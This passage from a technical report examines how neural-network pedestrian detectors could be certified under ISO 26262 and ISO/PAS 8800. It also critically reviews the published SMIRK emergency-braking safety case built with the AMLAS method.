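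Product certification would need test results that a certifier can rely on. TÜV SÜD writes that only a limited number of established procedures produce AI test results that are statistically valid and traceable enough for such an assessment. It has therefore partnered with QuantPi, a German company whose platform tests AI systems without needing access to their parameters or training data and reports the results with confidence limits. The partnership concerns industrial machinery and robots, but a perception supplier faces the same difficulty in producing usable test results.

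If a detector finds the pedestrian in all 3,000 independent test encounters, a statistician can say with about 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. A company could publish this confidence limit with a certificate, and a carmaker could use it. The limit would apply only to encounters like those in the test, so if the 3,000 scenes contained no parked lorries, it would not cover the woman in the example.

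ISO has begun work that could make assessments under ISO/PAS 8800 more uniform. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, records that work on a technical report, ISO/TR 25016, started on 2 June 2026. The same ISO working group on safety and artificial intelligence is responsible for the report. The British standards body has invited comments on the proposal, according to BSI's *PD ISO/TR 25016 Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. A technical report gives information and examples but sets no requirements. Worked examples for perception could still leave less room for interpretation, especially if they show which detection metrics and thresholds suit a given function.

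The specification is also being developed into a full standard. ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* on 7 October 2026 as project 8800-2, which is to be the part on general requirements in a series of International Standards. Like the specification, it covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles. Both projects are at an early stage, and certifiers still use the text of December 2024.

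## Giving a neural network an ISO 26262 integrity level

None of the certificates described so far names a trained network that holds an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Several engineers have argued that a network could earn one if developers adapted ISO 26262 instead of replacing it. The ASIL sets how rigorously developers must work, and Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, has tables that mark methods as recommended, highly recommended or neither at each level. At ASIL C and D, for example, it highly recommends that software keep its most important functions running when errors occur, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends an independent parallel channel. Whether a network can have an ASIL therefore depends largely on how many of these methods still work when no programmer wrote the rules the software follows.

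### Which software methods still work

Salay and Czarnecki reviewed all 83 methods in the 2011 edition of Part 6, so their counts refer to older tables than those in the second edition, which ISO published in 2018. They assumed that the network is one unit in otherwise hand-written software. An end-to-end network, which turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, has no separate units to check, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) advised ISO not to encourage such designs.

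The 2017 paper sorted the 34 methods for single units into those that work for a trained model as they stand, those that need adapting and those that do not apply. About 40% did not apply. The 2018 report discusses the unit methods one by one:

| Purpose | Methods | Verdict for a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the design, from plain language to formal notation | 4 | Developers already use all four |
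| Design and coding rules, such as no unconditional jumps | 10 | Do not apply, because they concern program code |
| Checking the design and code, for example by inspection or static analysis | 8 | Need adapting, and inspections and walk-throughs also need a network that people can interpret |
| Testing | 5 | Interface and resource tests work; fault injection and requirements-based tests need adapting; comparing a design model with its code does not apply |
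| Deriving test cases | 4 | Work if at least a partial specification exists |
| Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise | 3 | Do not apply directly, but researchers have proposed substitutes for networks |

Counted this way, 10 methods work, 13 need adapting and 11 fail, though the boundaries between these groups are a matter of judgement. Including the three code coverage measures would raise the number of failures to 14, or about 40% of the methods, as in the 2017 paper.

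Boundary value analysis is one of the methods that still work for a neural network, because it doesn't depend on how developers made the software. Testers choose inputs at the edge of the permitted range, such as a pedestrian at the greatest distance the specification covers. In a walk-through, colleagues read the code together to look for mistakes. For a network, developers would first need some way of explaining its behaviour, because people can't interpret millions of weights by reading them. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes doesn't apply at all, since a network has no such names. The rule is meant to keep code clear enough for people to spot bugs, and the 2017 paper suggests that ISO should instead require accepted ways of achieving that clarity.

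Because a simple count treats all methods as equally important, Salay and Czarnecki also gave two points to each highly recommended method and one point to each recommended method. They then calculated the share of points that remains when developers lack something the methods rely on. Without a specification, 50% of the points for verification and 52% of those for testing remain. With a specification but a network that nobody can interpret, 26% remain for verification and 97% for testing.

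A pedestrian detector usually lacks a complete specification, and its network is usually not interpretable. Salay and Czarnecki did not calculate this combined case, but their figures imply that at most 26% of the verification points and 52% of the testing points can remain, because a method that works without either property must also work when only one is missing.

### Replacing the missing specification

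Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write down whatever they can specify and add detailed requirements for the data. For a detector F that answers yes or no to an input I, there are two basic kinds of rule:

- A necessary condition holds for every pedestrian, so F(I) = yes implies that I meets the condition. Their example is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall.
- A sufficient condition settles the matter, so if I meets it, F(I) must be yes. Their example is a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all connected in the right way.

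If a detected pedestrian violates a necessary condition, the detection is a false alarm, which might cause needless braking. Only a sufficient condition can reveal a missed pedestrian, but to check it, another program would have to recognise legs and arms, which are as hard to specify as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, and it means that partial specifications help less with missed detections than with false alarms.

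Developers can avoid part of the problem by testing an invariant, F(g(I)) = F(I), where g is a change to the input I that should not change the output of the network F. If a camera network detects a pedestrian in an image but misses her when the image is shifted one pixel to the right, it has made an error. This test needs no definition of a pedestrian, but a network that misses her in both images also passes.

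The same report would also require developers to justify using a network at all, and to program any function they can specify completely. Salay and Czarnecki consider "detect obstacles within 10 meters" specifiable, given a suitable combination of sensors, but not pedestrian detection. The simpler function may be enough to avoid collisions, because a car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for people. But a radar can still miss a person next to a lorry if the lorry's echo masks theirs.

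Salay and Czarnecki read the standard strictly, as requiring developers at every ASIL to treat each failure on the test set as serious and assess it. Because networks normally fail on some test inputs, the report allows a maximum error rate that depends on the safety requirement and its ASIL, but it gives no rate for any level. If developers cannot get the errors below the limit, they have to add safeguards around the network.

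One such safeguard is a simpler program that monitors the network. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify network with a monitor that developers can verify to ASIL B, for a function that requires ASIL D. But if one element of such a pair is at B, ISO 26262 requires the other to reach B too. The network still needs an integrity level of its own unless the monitor reaches D.

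### exida's plan for using the existing documents

In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) assign the tasks of machine learning to the documents, called work products, that ISO 26262 already requires. Most of the team work at exida, a functional safety company. The data specification, for example, becomes part of the software safety requirements, and data labelling becomes part of the software unit design. Developers could then use the procedures and terms they already know.

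Radlak and colleagues begin with the vehicle instead of the software unit. By the time a project reaches the software, its architects may already have chosen a computer without enough capacity to run two different networks. Starting early also lets engineers list hazards that come from a network's limitations, following ISO 21448.

The example is a Level 3 lane-keeping system for dry motorways in daylight, at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that it misreads lane markings with an unfamiliar pattern, and the safety goal is to prevent the car from leaving its lane. Two networks with separate cameras are meant to check each other. In the safety analysis, the engineers discover that the networks have similar designs and were trained on the same data, so they would probably make the same mistakes, and one has to be replaced. In another analysis, they find that the second set of labels is a shifted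 copy of the first, although the two should be independent. Road tests then show that drivers can switch the system on in the rain.

These discoveries are invented, but they show how existing safety documents could reveal problems that a single accuracy figure would hide. Two networks trained on the same data could each score well and still both miss the same pedestrian, which would defeat the purpose of having two.

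Radlak and colleagues leave pass/fail criteria out of their proposal. In their sample requirement, the error in lane position must stay below "the defined threshold", which they do not define. They describe the work as preliminary because full validation would require developing a network and its dataset from the requirements, then testing them on the road. In *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020) took a related approach and surveyed the research for techniques that could support each major phase of development under the standard.

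The exida paper reports that 70% of the methods ISO highly recommends for software units work for networks directly or after adaptation, a somewhat higher share than the 2017 paper's overall figure implies. But it also points out that the earlier count left a gap, because nobody had examined how well the methods find the errors typical of networks. A method can be applicable and still find few of these errors. Randomly changing the weights, for instance, shows how damage affects a network, but not whether its training data included people beside parked lorries.

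### CARIAD's way of reaching a level

*Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, links test methods to the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) that a network reaches. Two CARIAD specialists, Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke, see a gap between the standards, because ISO 26262 has no specific guidance for machine learning and ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system can reach an ASIL.

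Their concept adds three phases to the life cycle: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. In each phase, developers define properties the result should have, such as robustness, interpretability and the handling of uncertainty, and test for them with specified methods. Each method has a "rigor" value for how effectively it achieves the property, and more effective methods lead to a higher ASIL.

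Gracić and Pawelke took the idea of rigor from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives. IEC 61508 ranks methods by the strength of the evidence they can provide. The lowest-ranked methods have no objective acceptance criteria, and the highest-ranked demonstrate by systematic reasoning that the software has the required property. This ranking may not carry over to networks. For example, a formal proof can establish that a network's answer stays the same under tiny changes to an image, even if that answer is wrong. Radlak and colleagues also note that IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence algorithms.

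Under ISO 26262, engineers derive the ASIL from a hazard, and the software requirement inherits it before development starts. CARIAD's concept instead works out the level a network has reached from the methods used to test it. The two approaches are compatible if a hazard analysis sets the required level, such as ASIL B, and the test methods must then add up to that level. To check that they do, an assessor would need the rigor value of each method, the rule for combining the values and the reasons for both, none of which CARIAD has published.

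The published evidence is statements from two people at Volkswagen who use the concept. Felix Stahl, who works on the early development of driver assistance, says it helped his team find and document "white spots" in the data for its model. Jonas Kaste says his team can now test performance by scenario, which provides objective criteria for releasing a model and reduces the need for lengthy tests in the car. CARIAD gives no detection results, no comparison with a team that worked without the concept and no assessment by an outside body.

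Since a gap in the data is a likely cause of missed pedestrians, Stahl's statement supports the claim that the concept improves development, but not the claim that a certain set of methods corresponds to a certain ASIL. Kaste's scenario figures could be more useful to a safety assessor than the ASIL if the scenarios include a pedestrian beside a parked vehicle and the team states how many misses it accepts there.

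### Two networks at the same level

Suppose a supplier develops two pedestrian detectors, A and B, for the same car and puts both through the same programme. The supplier specifies the data, has two people label each recording independently, tests the networks with noisy inputs and inputs at the edge of the permitted range, injects faults, and has an independent team review the results. Both detectors receive ASIL B(D).

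In the long run, A misses 8 out of every 100,000 pedestrians on a collision course and B misses 16. The acceptance criterion in the earlier illustration allowed one failure to brake in 10,000 such encounters, or 10 in 100,000. If the car relied on the detector alone, A would meet the criterion and B would not, although they have the same integrity level.

The tests may not reveal the difference between A and B. In 3,000 independent encounters, A would miss 0.24 pedestrians on average and B would miss 0.48. The chance that neither misses anyone is about 49%. There would then be no failures to assess, so the strict rule that developers must assess every failure on the test set would not help.

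The carmaker can still infer from the shared level that a programming error in the surrounding software is less likely to corrupt either network's output, and that the supplier is less likely to have left the labels unchecked or overlooked a known problem. But the carmaker can't compare how well the networks detect pedestrians, because the programme never set a requirement for that.

The supplier could add a target, for instance that the network miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 at distances up to 40 metres. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) describes how to derive such targets from the acceptable risk. The ASIL would then determine how thoroughly the supplier has to show that the network meets the target, and network B would fail. An ASIL always applies to a requirement, so a carmaker that buys an "ASIL B network" needs to know which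 requirement the network meets at that level.

### Rating a network's weaknesses like hazards

A more recent proposal applies the ASIL to a network's weaknesses. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, used ISO 26262's hazard analysis and risk assessment together with the corresponding method from the cybersecurity standard. They examined a camera perception module in a car with at least Level 3 automation and rated five limitations:

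- lack of generalisation, where the network fails in conditions it did not meet in training
- lack of efficiency, where it responds too slowly
- lack of explainability
- lack of plausibility, where it reports impossible things such as floating pedestrians
- lack of robustness, where small or malicious changes to the input mislead it.

Pavlitska and colleagues rated each limitation for severity, exposure and controllability, and assigned it an ASIL and a safety goal. They conclude that robustness and generalisation are among the key problems. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, based on their own judgement without accident data or a wider group of experts.

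The controllability ratings do not follow consistently from the assumed level of automation. Implausible outputs, such as a false obstacle that triggers a wrong manoeuvre, are rated C2 because the driver can possibly regain control. A delayed response is rated C3 because the driver cannot step in soon enough. But a Level 3 driver may be looking away in both cases, and sudden braking for a false obstacle, the main hazard in the SMIRK developers' workshop, may leave even less time. Lack of robustness is rated C3 for a different reason, that a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. With severity and exposure unchanged, moving from C2 to C3 raises the ASIL by one step, so the choice of automation level can decide which limitation gets the higher rating.

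Pavlitska and colleagues write that a lack of explainability is "not directly hazardous", yet they rate its controllability at C3 because the driver would be unaware of a malfunction. That malfunction would be some other error, such as a missed pedestrian, that poor explainability had kept the developers from finding, so rating explainability separately counts the error twice. Poor explainability affects the developers' work, so Salay and Czarnecki's 26% for verification is a better measure of it.

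The analysis also rates causes, whereas ISO 26262 rates what the car does. If the car fails to brake for the woman in a given traffic situation, the severity, exposure and controllability are the same whether the network was never trained on such a scene or a sticker on the lorry caused the error. Both limitations should therefore inherit the same ASIL from the same safety goal. Pavlitska and colleagues could describe perception as part of a vehicle function, since the standard's definition of an item allows this, but perception only outputs a list of objects, which cannot injure anyone until the rest of the car acts on it. Their ratings implicitly assume that no other sensor catches the error.

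Some of the safety goals are more useful than the ratings. The efficiency goal is to deliver results within a deadline, which engineers can specify, test and trace in the usual ISO 26262 way. The generalisation goal is "reliable detection" in scenarios nobody has seen. An ASIL D rating on that goal would require great rigour from the developers, but they would still need a definition of "reliable" and unseen scenarios to test.

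### Whether an ASIL ever stood for a failure rate

Defenders of ASILs for networks can reply that the level has never been a failure rate for ordinary software either. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults but not for programming errors, which it addresses by requiring rigorous development. A braking program can therefore be accepted at ASIL D without a figure for the number of bugs it contains.

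The reply is correct about the definition, and it also applies to conventional perception. An engineer can program a radar threshold detector to ASIL D without error, and it may still miss a pedestrian's weak echo next to a lorry. The ASIL does not indicate how many pedestrians the detector will miss. This problem predates neural networks, so the demand for a detection rate should apply to both kinds of detector, under ISO 21448.

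But the reply also depends on rigour reducing errors in a network as effectively as it does in ordinary code, which is much less certain. When a test of ordinary code fails, programmers can find and remove the fault, so they can correct every known error before the car goes on sale. Salay and Czarnecki contrast this with hardware, for which the standard accepts a very low failure rate because nobody can eliminate random faults. A network resembles hardware in that developers normally release it knowing that it fails on some inputs. They know its error rate on the test set, and a safety argument that omits this rate leaves out evidence that ordinary software does not produce.

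The methods also provide less support. Salay and Czarnecki's scores suggest that at most about a quarter of the verification methods still apply to a pedestrian-detection network, and decades of experience with programmed software cannot show how well methods adapted for networks work. Until developers can show that networks built to a higher ASIL have fewer dangerous misses than those built to a lower one, the link between the ASIL and the risk remains an assumption.

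An ASIL is easiest to defend for the parts around the trained model, such as the processor, the code that runs the network and the checks that its weights have not changed. An ASIL that covers the model itself can apply to only one version. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a very different network even from the same data, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. If the supplier retrains the network after a near miss with a woman beside a lorry, the new version may detect her but miss a cyclist whom the old one detected. The supplier would have to repeat the detection tests for all the required situations before giving the new version the same ASIL.

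## SMIRK: a published safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

The developers of SMIRK, a research prototype for pedestrian emergency braking, published nearly all the evidence behind their safety claim, whereas CARIAD and the certified suppliers have published little of theirs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, by Markus Borg and colleagues from Swedish research institutes and engineering firms, sets out a complete safety case for the prototype's neural network. They released the source code and 185 GB of images with the paper, so readers can check whether the results support the claim. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and the developers state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

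### From radar echo to brake signal

SMIRK has a radar and one forward-facing camera, and it uses them in a fixed order:

1. The radar detects an object and measures its distance and speed. SMIRK divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep moving as they are.
2. If that time is under four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used object-detection network. The network draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and gives it a confidence score.
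3. If there is a box, a second network checks whether its contents resemble the training images.
4. A few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

At 70 km/h, the highest speed allowed, a person standing in the road is four seconds away at 78 metres.

SMIRK brakes only if the radar detects an object and the camera network then identifies it as a person. Unlike the redundant pair in ASIL decomposition, this arrangement reduces needless braking but misses more pedestrians. If the lorry's echo masks the woman's, the network never receives the camera image, even if she is plainly visible in it. The safety case covers the camera network and its checks, but not the radar.

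The developers also kept the operational design domain very small so that they could produce a complete safety case. The domain is a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings through open green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The woman beside the lorry is outside this domain because it includes no towns or lorries.

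### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template for part of the safety argument with their own evidence. The SMIRK team counted 34 documents, datasets and other items that the method requires.

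| Stage | Claim the developers must support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's designers gave it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the trained model capture the intent of those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
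| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate enough | Reasons for the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks on the result |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its parameters and the development process are suitable, and the model passes internal tests | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Independent tests and, where possible, mathematical proof |
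| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them inside the complete system and during use | Tests of the whole system, and a log of known errors with the system's response to each |

Stage 2 turns a requirement about the road into one about images. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The network's version of this requirement is that its bounding box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A failure in stage 5 can send the developers back to collect more data or change a requirement.

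Stage 1 contains an explicit assumption that the system's designers have identified the right safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues leave the proof to the safety case for the whole system, and expect the acceptable level of risk to come from outside AMLAS. SMIRK has no safety case for a whole vehicle, so the assumption rests on the team's own hazard workshop. The paper's peer reviewers were the only outsiders to judge the finished argument.

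### One branch of the argument

AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents an argument as a tree diagram. Rectangles contain claims, called goals, and parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how smaller claims support a larger one. Circles, called solutions, point to evidence. Ovals and rounded boxes at the side hold assumptions, justifications and context, such as the dataset to which a claim applies. Reviewers can refer to each element by its label.

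The branch for stage 5 of SMIRK's case, slightly shortened, looks like this as text:

- Goal G5.1: the network satisfies all its safety requirements.
  - Goal G5.2: the people who verified the network were independent of those who developed it. Solution: the verification log.
  - Strategy S5.1: argue from tests. Justification J5.1: formal proof is not mature enough for a network as complex as YOLOv5.
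    - Goal G5.3: the network satisfies the requirements on the verification data.
      - Goal G5.4: the test results demonstrate this. Solution: the verification results.
      - Goal G5.5: the verification data are sufficient to check the intent of the requirements throughout the operational design domain. Solution: the verification log.
      - Goal G5.6: the test platform is representative of the platform on which the network will operate. Solution: the verification log.

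A reviewer can examine each claim separately. Engineers from the company Infotiv tested the network and had no part in developing it, which supports G5.2. Checking G5.4 only requires comparing numbers. G5.6 is almost true by definition, because SMIRK is designed to operate in the same simulator that produced the test images. A carmaker would have to show that simulated images and radar echoes are close enough to real ones.

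The objection that failure modes are incompletely covered applies to G5.5, because a verification log can show what the test data contain but not that they include every situation that matters. The diagram makes this weak point easy to find, although a circle doesn't indicate how strong the document it refers to is.

### The requirements and their origin

The developers set six numerical requirements for objects that the radar places less than four seconds away. Four of these limit detection errors, and the other two require the network to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process at least 10 images a second. Four further requirements, on robustness, are that the network must work throughout the domain and for pedestrians of any upright pose, size and appearance. The developers exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road.

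Most of the numbers come from earlier research. The team adapted requirements that Gauerhof and colleagues wrote in 2020 for a detector at pedestrian crossings. It took the first threshold, 93% accuracy, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed in the simulator that SMIRK could reach it. The simulator result shows that the target is achievable, but not that a car would be acceptably safe if it missed up to 7% of pedestrians in images from within 50 metres, as the second requirement allows.

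*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, describes a better way to derive a requirement, using stop signs as its example. The developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many images it will take of each, and how far away it must recognise a sign to stop comfortably. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign correctly in 95% of images taken within 80 metres. The paper doesn't show the calculation, so readers can't check the figure.

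### Eight pedestrians and five shapes

The developers generated all the images with scripts. They put each of the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue through 616 scenarios. In 560 of them, the figure crosses the road from the left or right, with four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances from 10 to 100 metres. In the other 56, it walks or runs along the road, towards the camera or away from it. The car stands still throughout. To test for needless braking, they also sent five geometric shapes across the road, in 20 scenarios each.

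AMLAS requires three separate datasets, and the team divided them by figure and shape:

| Dataset | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, business man | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Business woman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Keeping each figure in only one of the three sets is sound, because the network could otherwise score well by recognising three-dimensional models it already knew. However, the network learned what a pedestrian looks like from only three adults. The team compared the data with Swedish accident statistics to show that they are balanced. Children make up 12.5% of the collection and 12% of the country's pedestrian deaths. But every image of a child is in the verification set, so the training images include no children and lack this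 balance.

The team used about a fifth of the development data to choose the network's confidence threshold. It settled on 0.448, the value at which false detections occurred in 0.1% of those images.

### How the check for unfamiliar inputs works

SMIRK uses an autoencoder to look for "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers, here 1,024, and then rebuilds it. One trained on a particular kind of image rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK measures the average squared difference between the original and the copy, and rejects the detection if this exceeds 0.004. The team chose this limit so that, among the development images held back from training, the number rejected roughly matched the number that were unfamiliar.

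The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. It could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but it missed small objects such as cones because the background filled most of the image. They now give it only the contents of the network's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. They also switch the check off within 10 metres because the results there are unreliable.

The check examines only the boxes that the network has drawn, so it can cancel a detection but cannot recover a missed pedestrian. If the network finds nobody in an unfamiliar scene, the check gives no warning. It also cannot distinguish an unfamiliar object from an unfamiliar person.

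### The requirements that SMIRK met and missed

The verification set contains 208,884 images. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover together.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
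| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image in the system tests took 52 milliseconds to process, so SMIRK easily met the other two requirements.

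*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the fourth row contradicts this. The team's requirement is that the network miss a pedestrian in at most one image in 99% of five-image sequences, so at most 1% of sequences may be worse. The test report uses a limit of 3% without explaining the change. With the check, SMIRK's rate is more than twice the written limit.

Without the check, it meets that requirement but produces twice as many false detections as the third one allows. So neither version meets all the requirements as the team wrote them. The confidence threshold also carried over poorly from development to testing. It gave a false detection rate of 0.1% on the development images, where the only shape was a cylinder, and 0.42% on the internal test set, which included spheres and cones.

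The percentages in the first row are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Of the images that show a pedestrian within 80 metres, the network alone found 99.9%, and the network with the check found 98.0%.

### The construction worker

The developers also broke the results down by subgroup, as a test of fairness. The verification set contains only one figure of each kind, so its three groups are really three figures. These are the misses at all distances:

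| Figure | Images | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business woman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the children SMIRK failed to detect were more than 80 metres away, where they cover few pixels and the requirements do not apply. It missed 0.6% of the children within 80 metres.

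The network found the construction worker in almost every image, but the check then rejected more than 2,500 of those detections. The paper doesn't discuss these rejections, but his clothing is a plausible cause, because none of the three figures used for training wore work clothes. All the detections that the check wrongly rejected in the verification set were of pedestrians within 50 metres. If the three figures in that set appear about equally often at that range, as their identical scenarios suggest, the check rejected roughly 9% of the worker's images at that range.

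This percentage could understate the effect on the road, because once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps treating it as one whatever later images show. One badly rebuilt image of a pedestrian could therefore prevent SMIRK from braking for that person at all.

One safety requirement is that SMIRK identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and another is that it reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. These requirements conflict when, for example, the pedestrian is a construction worker, who does not resemble the training data. The developers chose to err towards rejection, in line with their hazard workshop's conclusion that needless braking is the main hazard. That choice would be hard to defend in a car whose driver may look away.

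In the internal tests, the check had added only 20 misses within 50 metres. The problem appeared when an independent team used new figures, which is why AMLAS requires separate verification data. The next step under AMLAS would have been to return to stage 3 and add more varied clothing to the training data, or to reconsider the threshold. The paper's log of known errors covers children far away, pedestrians at the edge of the image and the check's weakness at close range, but not the worker. After retraining with images of the worker, the team would have needed a new figure for verification, but it had already used all eight in the catalogue.

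Other checks for unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness. Several of SMIRK's developers worked with Henriksson and colleagues, who compared three such checks on networks trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. The simplest treats an input as unfamiliar if the network gives no class a high probability. ODIN first alters the picture slightly in a way that affects familiar and unfamiliar pictures differently. OpenMax uses distances from the training examples to estimate the probability of an unknown class.

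They then measured how many familiar pictures each method discards when its threshold is strict enough to reject 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With the DenseNet-121 network, the three methods discarded between 10% and 13% of the familiar pictures when the unfamiliar ones showed house numbers, and between 56% and 67% when the unfamiliar ones showed everyday objects. With the VGG16 network and random noise as the unfamiliar input, the methods discarded almost all the familiar pictures. A check that performs well against cones and pyramids may therefore perform badly against objects it wasn't tested on.

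### Tests of the complete system

For stage 6, the developers ran the complete SMIRK system through 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, and it never braked for a shape.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, she was 15 metres away when the test began, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting her. In the other, she ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. The developers attribute this to the short distance. But at a typical emergency deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car would have slowed to 3 or 4 metres per second by then, so the distance alone does not seem to explain the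 result. Both scenarios count as passes because the test only requires SMIRK to start braking.

The developers chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of starting point, distance, appearance, walking speed, direction and car speed. They used pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values, because many faults depend on only one or two factors. The paper claims complete pairwise coverage, but six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and 25 scenarios can cover at most 25 of them. Only one scenario in the published list has the pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ended in the collision at almost full speed.

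Even if the 25 encounters were independent and random, braking in all of them would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of such encounters. The image tests contain many more pictures, but most add little new information because they are a tenth of a second apart and come from 1,848 videos of three figures.

### What the simulator leaves out

The developers acknowledge the limits of their data. Simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, and apart from moving clouds the background hardly changes. Everything in the images that isn't a pedestrian serves as a negative example, teaching the network what to ignore, but these examples include only a road, fields, sky and a few geometric shapes. Real roads also have signposts, bins, trees and animals. The developers conclude that nobody yet knows how to specify negative examples for simulated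 data.

The simulated radar is even simpler. All eight figures have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share another, that of a plain sphere. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. A child reflects less radar energy than an adult, and a person beside a large metal object is harder to separate from it. The tests show how SMIRK behaves once the radar has detected the pedestrian, so they could not reveal either problem.

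The tests also provide little evidence about partly hidden pedestrians. The data requirements call for partial views, but the domain contains no object that could hide anyone. In the tests, a hidden pedestrian is one whose bounding box touches the edge of the image. In the 1,031 verification images of this kind, the network missed 16% of the pedestrians on its own and 22% with the check.

The safety case excludes deliberate attacks, as does ISO 21448. It also excludes interactions with the other assistance systems a real car would have. The developers believe that their requirements would carry over to real vehicles and that the data and deployment stages would change the most.

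Such a small domain should make a claim of complete coverage easier to defend, because with one road, one kind of weather and one pedestrian, a grid of speeds, angles and distances can cover much of what may happen. The construction worker still exposed a gap in the coverage of a property that the developers had listed among their robustness requirements. Their grid had ten values for distance but only eight for a person's entire appearance, three of which were used for training.

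The SMIRK developers used a method called capture-recapture to estimate how much work was left on their requirements and data specifications. Reviewers first inspected these documents separately. The less overlap there is between the defects that separate reviewers find, the more defects are likely to remain. The developers made no such estimate for unknown driving scenarios, and the safety case doesn't include any random sample of road situations that would make one possible.

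### Later work on AMLAS and SMIRK

Paterson and colleagues go further than SMIRK on the weakest claim, that the verification data are sufficient. They want testers to gather data with an "adversarial mindset", over-representing difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly obscured sign in fog and low light. They also suggest increasing the fog until the detector fails its requirement, then comparing that level with the fog expected in use. SMIRK's verification set contains new figures and shapes, but the same weather and scenarios as the training set. The journal version adds a branch for mathematical proofs that small changes to an image do not alter the result, though the methods don't yet scale to many industrial networks. It also describes complete coverage as unlikely for most real systems.

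*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development, not fully covering systems that keep learning or adapting in use, and relying on manual work. The criticism about manual work fits SMIRK, whose developers found that even a minimal domain produced a large safety case. They suggested using SMIRK to study how to update a safety case when the domain grows, for example to include a second pedestrian or a parked vehicle.

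*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) places checks like SMIRK's within a similar life cycle of requirements, data, training and verification. For the construction worker, the useful change would be a requirement limiting how many real pedestrians the check may reject. SMIRK's requirements limit the combined misses of the network and its checks, so a harmful check can go unnoticed if that limit is generous.

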